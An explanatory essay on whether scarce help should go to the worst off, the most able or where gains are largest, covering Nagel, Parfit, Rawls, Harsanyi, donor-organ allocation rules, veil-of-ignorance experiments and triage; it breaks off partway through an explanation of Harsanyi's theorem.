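# Helping the Worst Off or the Most Able When Help Is Scarce

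## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Distributive ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be distributed among people. One of its long-running disputes is whether help that cannot go to everyone should go first to the worst off, to the most able, or to whoever would gain most from it. For example, a school has limited hours of extra teaching, and a hospital may have one donor liver and forty patients. Hospitals, schools and aid agencies make such choices every week, often without stating which answer they have picked. Here, "improvement effort" means any limited resource, such as money, teaching, care or attention, that someone spends on making people better off or more capable.

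The philosopher Thomas Nagel illustrated the dispute with a family in his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*. A parent who is changing jobs has to move with two children, one healthy and quite happy, the other with a painful disability. The family could move to an expensive city, where the disabled child could get special medical treatment and schooling, but they would have less to live on and the neighbourhood would be unpleasant and dangerous for the healthy child. Or they could move to a semi-rural suburb, where the healthy child, who loves sports and nature, would have a free and agreeable life, but the disabled child would go without the treatment.

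Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would gain from the city, because treatment would leave the disabled child "only less miserable". He also stipulates that the family's resources are too stretched to make up the loss to whichever child loses out. Otherwise, the parent might choose the suburb and spend the savings on treatment, which would greatly reduce the conflict between the children's interests.

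Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, put figures on the choice, with higher numbers for a better life:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 |

So the suburb is worth 5 units to the healthy child, and the city is worth 1 unit to the disabled child. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, though Parfit warns that such figures suggest a precision that doesn't exist, even in principle. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the disabled child, but he allows that other considerations might outweigh the urgency. He then adds a third child, as healthy and happy as the first, and finds the urgency unchanged. If that child also stood to gain 5, the suburb's lead would grow from 4 units to 9, and many readers will start to waver there. Nagel wavers too, saying later in the lecture that no plausible theory can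 ignore numbers completely.

A person's *level* is how well off that person is before help arrives. Here the sensible baseline is how each child would fare if the parent chose in favor of the other, so the healthy child's level is 20 and the disabled child's is 9. A *gain* is how much better off a person is with help than they would be without it. The healthy child would gain 5 and the disabled child 1. A pupil who would have learned to read anyway gains little from a reading tutor, however much her reading improves during the tutoring.

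A *spillover* is a benefit or harm that reaches people other than the recipient. The family would choose the city for the disabled child's sake, and the healthy child would have to live with its dangerous streets. The parents would also live there, on less money, but Parfit's table doesn't include them. The disabled child would suffer from the family's poverty too, but that harm reduces his own gain, so it is not a spillover.

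### What a fixed budget does to the question

The family faces a dilemma because it can't have both the treatment and the suburb. Scarcity turns one child's treatment into the other child's loss, which economists call an opportunity cost. Maynard (1998), in *Our Certain Fate*, defines it for health care as the value that resources would have provided in another use. The health economist Alan Williams (1988) argues that when an economic analysis asks at whose expense a patient gets treatment, it has to interpret "expense" as opportunity cost. The answer is then the people who go without, rather than the more natural answer of whoever pays the bill, which in a public system means taxpayers.

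With a fixed budget, a better test of help is whether it does more good than what it replaces. Asking only whether it does good is the wrong test, because nearly everything on offer would pass. Williams, quoted by Maynard, defines rationing in health care as denying someone an intervention that "everyone agrees would do them some good".

Donor hearts make the point starkly. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that allocates donor organs in the UK, announced significantly higher priority for children when a suitable adult heart becomes available. Until then children had stood behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), and doctors and families had objected that children waited five times as long. The new rule creates no new hearts. When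 a child moves up the queue, some adult moves down. The change may well be right, but the fact that it helps sick children can't establish that, since the old rule helped sick adults. (What such choices displace in practice, in money and lives, is a matter for measurement, and a later section takes it up.)

"More good" could mean a bigger gain, or a smaller gain that matters more because of who receives it. People who agree entirely about opportunity cost can still disagree about which meaning to use.

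### Three rules for choosing

Suppose there is one place on a programme and three candidates for it. The numbers are units of well-being.

| | Level | Gain from the place | Level after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Ben | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Cleo | 90 | 5 | 95 |

A *lowest-start* rule gives the place to Ana, a *highest-finish* rule to Cleo, and a *largest-gain* rule to Ben. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, states all three formally, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster's study of how institutions share out scarce goods. If *w* is a person's welfare, the rules choose the person with the smallest *w* before help, the largest *w* after help, or the largest increase in *w*. Das gives a real example of each. Homelessness services in most of the United States look for the most vulnerable people. Some selective public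 schools admit children who are extremely gifted. Battlefield medics pass over soldiers who will recover without help and those nobody can save, and go to the rest.

Two of these rules take no account of what the help achieves. The lowest-start rule would still give Ana the place if her gain fell from 4 to a tenth of a unit. The highest-finish rule would give it to Cleo even if she gained nothing, because she is already at 90 and nobody else gets past 48. Das notes this about selective schools, whose pupils may finish on top even if the school contributed little. The largest-gain rule takes no account of people's levels. If Ben and Cleo swapped levels, so that he started at 90 and she at 40, the place would still go to Ben. This rule does produce the largest total, 148 across the three people, compared with 145 if Cleo gets the place and 144 if Ana does.

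Few people defend any of the rules in such a simple form. Nagel considers the version in which any improvement for a worse-off person takes priority over any improvement for a better-off one, and finds it "not especially plausible". He would treat a large improvement for someone somewhat better off as more urgent than a very small one for the worst off. Prioritarianism also considers both how well off people are and how much they would gain. It holds that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.

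### The same rules with donor livers

British transplant doctors had to choose among these rules when allocating livers. The National Health Service considered three goals, each of which would pick a different person, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. "Need" puts the sickest first. "Utility" puts first the people who would live longest after a transplant. This is the highest-finish rule, and utilitarian philosophers use the word "utility" differently. "Benefit" puts first the people who would gain the most extra life from a transplant, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as expected survival with the liver minus expected survival without it.

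Before choosing a rule, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant simulated a year of allocation under each one, using 1,287 patient registrations and 629 donors from 2013. The agency's paper *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the results. Patient-years here are the years a patient is expected to live after joining the list, including time before and after surgery.

| Rule | Died, or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years |
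|---|---|---|
| Need (lowest start) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility (highest finish) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit (largest gain) | 48 | 5,262 |
| Scheme then in use | 93 | 4,581 |

The highest-finish rule did worst of the three even on total years of life, though it is meant to get the most life out of each liver. This is probably because the patients who do best after surgery tend to be less sick, and many of them could have waited. Their finishing level is high, but they would have had much of that survival anyway.

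The largest-gain rule beat the lowest-start rule by only 75 patient-years, about 1.4 per cent, and the two tied on deaths and removals. They often agree because the sickest liver patients also have a great deal to gain. The lowest-start rule in the simulation also had a safeguard, offering a liver only to patients with a better than even chance of surviving five years. These figures are all predictions from survival models. The results could be very different in a field where the worst off respond poorly to help.

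The UK adopted the benefit rule in March 2018 for livers from donors who had died by brain-death criteria. The United States and most other countries that rely on deceased donors mainly try to prevent deaths on the waiting list. Hann and Neuberger (2023) call both goals valid and ethical in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, but observe that either kind of rationing turns away some people who would benefit, on the grounds that they would not benefit "enough".

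Even a rule as simple as "largest gain" involves choices about how to measure gain. The British score compares survival over five years only, so nobody can gain more than five years on it, however young. In *NLOS*, a statement issued in September 2025, PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, complained of long waits and attributed them to the way the scheme weights age. Most of its members are diagnosed early in adult life. The charity was replying to a draft official review, and it backed the draft's proposal for a needs-based score that would include quality of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since announced that the review is complete and moving to implementation, so Britain may be moving back towards a version of lowest start.

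*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on computer methods for distributing help. The most common criterion was vulnerability in health care and disaster relief, and the outcome after help in organ transplantation. Only about a third of the papers considered the ethics of the goal they had chosen.

### Why money is the wrong unit

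The figures for Ana, Ben and Cleo stand for well-being, not money. The distinction matters because the same sum can do much more for one person than for another. An extra £1,000 a year doubles the income of a woman living on £1,000 but raises the income of a man living on £50,000 by only 2 per cent. Economists call the general pattern diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more of a good someone already has, the less difference more of it usually makes. One common model treats well-being as the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage rises count as equal gains. On that model the £1,000 adds about 35 times as much to the woman's well-being as to the man's, though this ratio follows from the logarithmic formula and not from measurements of the two people.

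Nagel points out that this gives a reason to share equally that doesn't depend on special concern for the poor. If the total amount of a good and the number of recipients are fixed, an even split produces the most utility. He notes exceptions for goods that some people want much more than others do, such as recordings of bird song. A larger problem he raises is that redistribution may shrink the total by weakening incentives to work and invest.

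There are two separate reasons to give the £1,000 to the poorer woman. The money would probably benefit her more than it would benefit the man. And even a benefit of the same size might matter more if it went to her, because her life is going worse. Someone who cares only about the total benefit will accept the first reason and reject the second. We can't tell the two reasons apart if we measure benefits in pounds.

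That is why Parfit insists that each unit in his table be a roughly equal benefit, whoever gets it. A rise from 9 to 10 helps a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. It makes sense to ask whether the first rise matters more only if the benefits are equal in this way. Nagel's stipulation about the smaller gain serves the same purpose. Because the disabled child gains less, a parent who chooses the city can't be doing so to produce the larger benefit. Parfit allows the units to represent health, length of life, education and other substantive goods, as well as happiness.

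Nobody has an instrument that measures well-being in such units. Elster (2012) observes in *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons* that institutions comparing possible recipients use proxies for well-being more often than well-being itself. A transplant service uses blood tests and predicted survival, and a school uses marks. These proxies usually leave something out. For example, Hann and Neuberger note that neither the American nor the British approach to allocating livers includes the quality of life of the people waiting.

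### The most able and the richest

The word "elite" can refer to the *most able*, who have the highest talent or achievement in some field, or to the richest, who have the most money. These groups overlap only in part, since a gifted mathematician can be poor and a rich heir can lack talent. Cleo is at the top of her table, but her 90 measures well-being, so it doesn't show whether she is elite in either sense.

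Arguments for concentrating effort on the most able appeal to the discoveries those people might make or the good their work might do for others. These arguments don't apply to people who merely have money. Das lists admission of the gifted under the highest-finish rule, but puts "legacy" admission, the preference some universities give to the children of former students, under power and influence.

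In practice the two can be confused. Das recalls the committee in Seattle that decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis, then a scarce treatment for kidney failure. Its members relied heavily on their own ideas of social worth, which were based largely on economic status. They may have believed they were choosing the people who contributed most, but to a considerable extent they were choosing the prosperous.

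Spillovers also complicate the choice. Suppose Cleo is an engineer, and a place on the programme would lead her to design something that raised Ana's well-being by 5. Ana would finish at 15, one unit higher than if she had taken the place herself, so someone who cared only about Ana would have to give the place to Cleo.

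## The case for helping the worst off first

Anyone drawn to the city in Nagel's example has to explain why 1 unit for the disabled child should outweigh 5 for the healthy one. The lowest-start rule explains this badly because it ignores the size of gains. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) offered prioritarianism, which he called the Priority View, as a better explanation. It gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still take precedence.

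Utilitarians, who want the largest total of well-being, also tend to help people at the bottom, but only because such people are usually easier to help. Parfit's view gives them priority even when they are harder to help. In *Prioritarianism* (2022), the philosopher Richard Arneson separates the two views with an example in which someone can give a bowl of gelato to either Dolores or Felicity. Dolores has been homeless on and off for much of her adult life and mentally ill since adolescence, and her lifetime well-being is 800 units. Felicity is rich, loved and accomplished, and hers is 10,000. Dolores would gain only 1 unit from the gelato, because she has bad teeth and will drop most of it, while Felicity, who gets a great deal out of everything, would gain 3. A utilitarian has to give it to Felicity, but Arneson would give it to Dolores, and he admits that here he can only appeal to the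 reader's intuition.

Felicity also shows that priority differs from diminishing marginal utility. Utilitarians have a reason to help the poor because extra money usually benefits people less the richer they are, but that reason fails in the case of Felicity, who would be delighted by yet another yacht. Such exceptions don't undermine Parfit's claim, because it is a moral claim about benefits, not a generalisation about what money does. Resources have diminishing marginal utility, Parfit wrote, and "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance".

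Most prioritarians look at how a person's whole life goes, which has some awkward results. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring only a little relief, and everyone involved would rather have a holiday, so priority to the worse off favours the holidays. Arneson accepts a similar result. He would not favour saving Felicity from a broken leg over giving Dolores a great holiday in the Alps merely because a broken leg is a harm and a holiday is a treat. Others think that pain has a special urgency, whoever suffers it, a view Parfit sets aside without calling it absurd.

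### Equality and levelling down

Perhaps the city appeals because it narrows the gap between the two children. Nagel himself used the language of equality. Parfit doubts that equality moved Nagel, and asks whether treating the disabled child would be any less urgent if he had no healthy sibling. If not, the gap wasn't the reason to choose the city. Parfit compares people living at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to Dolores matters more because her life is going badly, and it would matter as much if Felicity had never existed.

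People who think inequality is bad in itself also face what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. They must accept that removing inequality is an improvement in one way, however it happens. Suppose a disaster lowers Ben from 40 and Cleo from 90 to Ana's level of 10. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone, so these egalitarians must say the disaster was good in one way. Parfit's harsher example is blinding everyone who can see, which would end the relative disadvantage of blind people without making them better off.

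Egalitarians can reply that the disaster is terrible on balance, since hardly any of them care only about equality. Larry Temkin, a philosopher whom Parfit quotes, agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He doesn't conclude that we should blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." This position is consistent, but it doesn't quite meet the objection that nothing about the blinding is good. Parfit thought the objection had great force but wasn't decisive. That seems right, since a person who sees some small good in the levelled world has made no error that an opponent could point to.

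Prioritarians hold that every benefit counts for something, so in their view an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody is worse overall and in no way better.

Some egalitarians also escape the objection. They think inequality is unjust only when people bring it about, so they have no reason to welcome a disaster that removes it. Parfit argues against them with a case he calls the Divided World, in which the two halves of humanity don't know of each other's existence, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 145. Many would prefer the second outcome although the average is lower. These egalitarians can't call the first outcome unjust, because nobody has done wrong. A prioritarian can say that the 45 units gained by the worse-off half count for more than the 55 lost by the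 other half.

The Divided World is weak grounds for choosing between two theories, and Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, a survey of the debate, thinks the question is unsettled. He argues that some objections based on choice under risk, which belong with the case for the largest gain, push prioritarians towards recasting their view as one about what people owe each other, which is the kind of view their egalitarian rivals already hold. The dispute matters less than it might seem for deciding where to send help, because both camps would send it to Dolores.

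### How much priority?

On the priority view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of *f*(*w*) across everyone, where *w* is a person's lifetime well-being and *f* is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly. Every gain adds to the sum because *f* always rises, so levelling down can never be an improvement. Because *f* rises ever more slowly, a unit of well-being adds more when it goes to someone worse off. Economists express this second property as the Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better, as long as none is lost in the transfer and the recipient doesn't end up better off than the giver. If *f*(*w*) were simply *w*, the formula would be utilitarian.

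Applied to the three candidates for one place on a programme, it gives different answers for different choices of *f*:

| | Rise in well-being | Increase in the square root | Increase in the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 to 14 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Ben | 40 to 48 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Cleo | 90 to 95 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The numbers can be compared only within a column. Ben wins narrowly with square roots, and Ana wins easily with logarithms. A square root is *w* to the power 0.5, and lowering the power to 0.45 would be enough to give Ana the place.

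So "priority" is a family of views, and anyone who uses one has to choose how strong it should be. Parfit accepts that his view doesn't settle how much priority the worse off should get, and he says we must use our judgement. The next table shows what four versions imply for the cases so far, from no priority at the top to strong priority at the bottom.

| *f*(*w*) | Ana, Ben or Cleo | Nagel's family | Divided World | Gelato |
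|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Ben | Suburb | Half at 100, half at 200 | Felicity |
| Square root of *w* | Ben | Suburb | Half at 100, half at 200 | Dolores |
| Logarithm of *w* | Ana | Suburb | Everyone at 145 | Dolores |
| −1/*w* | Ana | City | Everyone at 145 | Dolores |

Surprisingly, logarithms still favour the suburb on Parfit's figures, even though they count a small gain at level 10 nine times as much as the same gain at level 90. Choosing the city requires something like −1/*w*, under which the ratio is 81 to 1. Parfit's figures are only illustrations, so we can't use them to decide which version is correct. But they show that a person can sincerely favour the worse off and still disagree with Nagel about the children.

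The answer also depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to everyone's level changes nobody's gain, but it makes the ratio between Ben's level and Ana's much smaller, and a prioritarian who uses logarithms would then give the place to Ben. Such a prioritarian therefore has to say what a life at zero is like, as well as how to measure the distance between lives.

Weber shows that multiplying each person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on where the person started can lead to levelling down. Suppose three people are at 90, 10 and 10, and the weight is 1 divided by the square of the starting level. One policy drops the first person to 10, lifts the second to 90, and lowers the third to 9. The weighted gain is 0.8 and the weighted losses total about 0.02, so the policy counts as a large improvement. A second policy then drops the second person back to 10 and returns the third to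 10. The weighted gain is 0.012 and the weighted loss is 0.010, so this also counts as an improvement. Everyone is now at 10, and nobody is better off than at the start. The proper formula avoids this problem by weighting each unit separately, so that a given unit has the same weight whether it is gained or lost.

### Rawls and the strict version

Giving ever more priority to the worst off leads towards maximin, the rule that the lowest level should be as high as possible. The best-known principle of this kind is the difference principle of John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his requirement that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". This rules out inequality that does nothing for the people at the bottom, but it can allow high pay for surgeons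 if the poorest patients end up better off because of it.

Rawls's principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to individual decisions such as where a parent should live or whom a surgeon should treat. It ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It measures people's positions by what he called primary goods, which include income, rather than by well-being.

Rawls's most famous argument for the difference principle is a thought experiment in which people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, tastes or social position. Nobody can rig the rules in their own favour, so Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, because a cautious person in their situation would make the worst position as good as possible. They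 are deciding the whole course of their lives and their descendants' lives, they have no sound basis for working out the odds of landing in any given position, and some positions could be terrible.

The economist John Harsanyi had used almost the same device in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that if I have an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, my expected well-being is the average, so I should choose the society with the highest average. He and Rawls disagree about how to treat risk when the odds are unknown. The veil makes the choice impartial but doesn't settle how cautious the chooser should be, so it can't support the difference principle without another argument.

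The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the case for caution supports ruling out calamity, but does not support improving an already tolerable worst outcome regardless of how much everyone else loses. We insure our houses, for example, because losing one with no money to buy another would be a calamity.

### What people choose behind a veil

Two political scientists, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought philosophers were unlikely to settle this from their armchairs and took it to the laboratory. They put students into groups of five at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Each student read about four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. The principles were to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average, to maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between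 richest and poorest. A practice problem offered four distributions of household income, including these two:

| Income class | Third distribution | Fourth distribution |
|---|---|---|
| High | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $14,000 | $15,000 |

Maximin selects the fourth distribution because it gives the poorest class more than any of the others do. Compared with the third, it gives the poorest class $1,000 more and the richest class $10,000 less, and the two classes below the richest also get less.

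In the main version of the experiment, the group talked for as long as it liked and then voted by secret ballot. If all five students agreed on a principle, the experimenters could pay them only from distributions that fit it, and a random draw put each student in an income class. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In other versions, students had to earn their pay by correcting spelling mistakes, and they chose a principle without knowing what the task would be.

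Agreement came easily. Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, only seven failed to reach one, all in Poland, where the organisers had by mistake cut discussion to five minutes. Counting every group that made a choice, the results were:

| Principle | Groups out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Highest average above a guaranteed floor | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap | 7 |
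| Highest possible floor (Rawls) | 1 |

The discussions resemble Hare's argument about insurance. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others worried that a high income floor would weaken the incentive to work. The North American groups set floors averaging between about $10,000 and $11,300, a little above the poverty line Frohlich and Oppenheimer used. Polish groups set theirs at nearly $20,000.

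This counts against the prediction that people behind a veil would choose the difference principle, but the evidence is limited. Each $10,000 of income in the practice rounds was worth one real dollar, while Rawls had in mind whole lives. The students also still knew their own talents and politics. In a 1995 introduction to his *Political Liberalism*, Rawls later accepted a guaranteed minimum, with general well-being raised as far as possible above it, as one of the reasonable views of liberal justice, though he still preferred his own.

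Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report results that look much more favorable to Rawls in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies using a tree-harvesting game. Each player had one of four fields, some thick with trees and others sparse, and earned a bonus for every tree harvested. Players chose whether an AI assistant would help those with the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible by working in the thick ones. Some players knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

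Not knowing their position made people more likely to help the worst off. In the first study it multiplied the odds of that choice by about nine, though with only 239 recruits the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 38. In the next three studies the odds were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The choice also tended to last. In the second study the researchers gave players a new field, told them their position, and asked them to choose again. Some who had first favoured the worst off would now lose money by repeating that choice. Among these players, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field from the start.

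Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains this better than fear of a bad draw. Whether players mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice far better than their general attitude to risk did. This evidence is only suggestive, because people gave their reasons after choosing and may have chosen the most respectable one. Oddly, in the fourth study, players behind the veil still favoured the worst off when they knew that the other players were computer programs. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the outcomes. The veil then had no clear effect, so it apparently matters that people read the words "most disadvantaged".

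The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because players in the harvesting game had only two options, and neither combined a guaranteed minimum with the highest average above it. Someone who wants a decent minimum and otherwise cares about the total would have had to favour the worst off in that game, but could choose their preferred rule in the other experiment. Together, the experiments suggest that impartial people give the worst off extra but limited weight. They can't show that people are right to do so, but if the veil is a good test of fairness, they are some evidence about what is fair.

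### Two objections that pull in opposite directions

Strict priority can use up a whole budget for very little benefit, because nobody else gets help as long as it does anything for the person at the bottom. Suppose a programme has 300 places, and each would raise Ana by only a tenth of a unit. Under maximin, she gets every place until she reaches Ben's level of 40, so she takes all 300 and gains 30 units. If the places had gone to 300 people like Ben instead, they would have gained 8 units each, or 2,400 in total.

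Rawls replied that examples of this kind were too abstract to count against a principle meant for real institutions. His reply has some force, because if a change gives the rich $10,000 and costs the poor $1,000, a government can tax the rich and repay the poor. But it works only where the winners can compensate the losers. A donor heart can't be divided, and Nagel stipulated that his family couldn't afford to make up either child's loss. Many decisions about scarce help are like these, and strict priority is very hard to defend in them. The weighted versions don't have this problem. Even −1/*w*, the strongest in the table, would give the first place to Ben if Ana stood to gain only a tenth of a unit.

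Weighted priority has a different weakness, because it adds people's gains together. Ana's rise from 10 to 14 is a large change in a bad life, but the formula would favour a large enough crowd of people at level 90 who could each gain a tenth of a unit, about as much as a slightly better lunch. The crowd must number just over 40 for a utilitarian, about 110 with square roots, about 300 with logarithms, and about 2,300 with −1/*w*. Stronger priority raises the number, but for any fixed *f* of these kinds, enough lunches outweigh Ana's gain. The problem disappears only in the limit, at maximin, which faces the first objection.

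One solution is not to add up benefits across people. *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (Lange 2016) compares two theories on which a distribution must be justifiable to each person separately, according to the strength of that person's claim. In the simplest version, we compare Ana with each member of the crowd in turn. None of them has a claim nearly as strong as hers, so she gets the help however many of them there are. Nagel reasoned this way when he added a third, healthy child to his example and found the disabled child's case no less urgent.

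But the results can be just as bad if the number of people never counts. Suppose we can help either Ana or a million people at level 11, and everyone we help would gain 4 units. Each of the million has a very slightly weaker claim than Ana, so she wins every one-to-one comparison. I doubt anyone could believe that we should therefore help her and leave a million people almost as badly off as she was.

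A compromise is to add up only those claims that are strong enough to compete with the strongest one. This would count the people at level 11 but not the lunches. It matches most people's reactions to the two cases, though someone has to set the threshold, and any sharp line will look arbitrary to the people just below it. A prioritarian might also accept the original result, on the grounds that 300 small benefits are still benefits and that the formula protects Ana far better than utilitarianism does. That answer is respectable when the gap in need is modest, but harder to accept if Ana is in agony.

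### Dolores, Felicity and responsibility

Arneson stipulates that Dolores's troubles are not her fault and that Felicity deserves no credit for her success. Without this stipulation, some people's sympathies will shift, because Dolores has broken the rules of every halfway house that took her in, while Felicity may have worked hard to become a sensible person who gets a lot out of life. Arneson sees why this might matter, but warns that such thoughts start to look like "an excuse for not helping".

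It is hard to say how much of anyone's position is their own doing. Parfit starts with pure windfalls, like manna that falls on some people and not on others. He then considers farmers who work equally hard on good and bad soil, and people who work equally hard with unequal talents. Nobody deserves their soil or the talents they were born with. Effort, which many people treat as another matter, depends partly on the ability to make an effort, and people may be born with or without that too. Dolores's illness, for example, may be the reason she can't keep to the rules.

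Parfit's argument shows at most that Felicity has no special claim to her advantages. Utilitarians can accept every step and still give Felicity the gelato, so the reason to prefer Dolores has to come from the priority view itself.

Arneson is willing to add desert to that view, so that a gain matters more the worse off and the more deserving its recipient is. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) considers two possible meanings of desert. One is prudence, so that a person who wasted her money has a weaker claim than someone equally poor through bad luck. The other is moral effort. Adler argues that both face problems when our choices affect how deserving people are, as the rules of a welfare scheme might.

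A small example shows why. Pat and Quinn are both at 10, and one of them can have an extra unit.

| Outcome | Pat's level | Quinn's level | More deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | Pat |
| B | 10 | 11 | Pat |
| C | 10 | 11 | Quinn |
| D | 11 | 10 | Quinn |

If desert counts, A is more just than B because the unit goes to the more deserving person, and C is more just than D for the same reason. Suppose also that two outcomes are equally just if everyone is equally well off in both. Then B and C are equally just, and so are D and A. It follows that A is more just than B, B is as just as C, C is more just than D, and D is as just as A, so A would have to be more just than itself.

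One of these commitments has to be given up, and Adler gives up desert. He thinks that justice between people depends on how each of them fares, so if everyone fares the same in two outcomes, neither is more just. A defender of desert will reply that this begs the question, because to care about desert is to hold that A and D are not equally just. Arneson agrees with the defender, and is prepared to say that well-being is not the only thing that makes an outcome better.

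The disagreement matters less for Dolores because even if she were partly to blame, her claim would only lose some of its weight. How much it could lose before Felicity got the gelato again depends on the strength of priority. With square roots, Dolores's claim is less than a fifth stronger than Felicity's, so a modest discount for bad choices would reverse the result. With logarithms, it is about four times as strong, so Dolores would still come first even if she bore considerable blame.

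## The case for going where the gain is largest

A utilitarian counts a unit of well-being the same whoever has it, and so gives the gelato to Felicity, who would gain more from it. How well off the two women are matters only as evidence of how much each would gain, and Arneson has already stipulated those gains.

*Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (Woodard 2019) defines utilitarianism by three claims: the goodness of outcomes explains which acts are right, only well-being is good in itself, and an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in it. A prioritarian can accept the first two claims but not the third.

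Arneson had only an intuition to set against the sum, and the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Egalitarianism Is False*, doubts that it is worth much. The blogger points out that nearly everything people handle has diminishing returns. The first banana is very good and the fiftieth is worthless. People learn this pattern and then apply it to well-being itself, although a measure of well-being already accounts for it. The worry is fair, since nobody has direct experience with units of well-being. But that equal gains count equally is also an intuition, so utilitarians need an argument too.

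### Where the largest gains usually are

In practice, utilitarians usually end up helping the poor, because money does more for people who have little of it. On the logarithmic model, a utilitarian would send £1,000 to the woman living on £1,000 a year, and not to the man living on £50,000, even if £970 of it went missing on the way. (Whether poor households really gain this much is a question for evidence, and a later section takes it up.)

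Giving help where the gain is largest favours the worst off less strongly when the help isn't money. A laptop does little for someone without electricity. A drug may cure early disease but barely slow advanced disease, in which case the people who gain most are neither the healthiest nor the sickest. Reaching one remote village may cost as much as reaching twenty families in a town. When help builds on what people already have, those at the top gain most, as a violinist who can already play the concerto does from a masterclass.

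Triage is the best-known practice that follows gain rather than level. It means sorting casualties when medics can't treat everyone at once. A common scheme for disasters has four categories: immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant. "Expectant" patients are those the medics expect to die whatever they do with the staff and supplies they have. They are the worst off by any medical measure, and they get comfort instead of surgery. Some invented figures show why:

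| Casualty | Chance of survival without surgery | With surgery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Severe bleeding | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Crushed chest | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

The time each treatment takes also matters. Suppose a surgeon has three hours and could use them all to raise one patient's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, or spend an hour on each of three others and raise each one's chance by 40 points. Treating the three saves 1.2 lives on average, compared with 0.7 for treating the one, so the surgeon should treat the three. Comparing claims one pair at a time would instead favor the single patient, who stands to gain more than any one of the others.

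Ordinary emergency departments also practise triage, but they see the most urgent cases first. They can do this because everyone will get treatment eventually, and the most urgent patients lose most by waiting.

Triage counts heavily against maximin, which would put the patient with the crushed chest first. It is a much weaker objection to weighted priority, because a gain of 60 points beats a gain of 5 under any moderate weighting, so a doctor can practise triage without being a utilitarian. Most prioritarians also care about how well a person's whole life goes, and a doctor can tell little from a casualty's wounds about how well the previous forty years went.

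### Harsanyi's argument from risk

Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each person and gave no reason for adding, according to Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi supplied a reason in 1955. His argument is separate from his thought experiment about having an equal chance of being anyone, and it has three premises:

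- What is better for each person, when outcomes are uncertain, follows expected utility theory. In this theory each outcome has a number, its utility, and one gamble is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- What is better overall also follows expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this principle ex ante Pareto, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows how things will turn out.

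Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain the proof. Here is their argument with numbers added, for two people, Iris and Joel.

1. *Make a scale for each person.* Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is 1 and a coconut 0. For Iris, an apple is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, so her apple is 0.6. By the same test, Joel's strawberry is 0.8.
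2. *Make a scale for outcomes overall.* Two bananas are 1 and two coconuts are 0. Suppose that a banana for one person and a coconut for the other is 0.5, whoever gets the banana.
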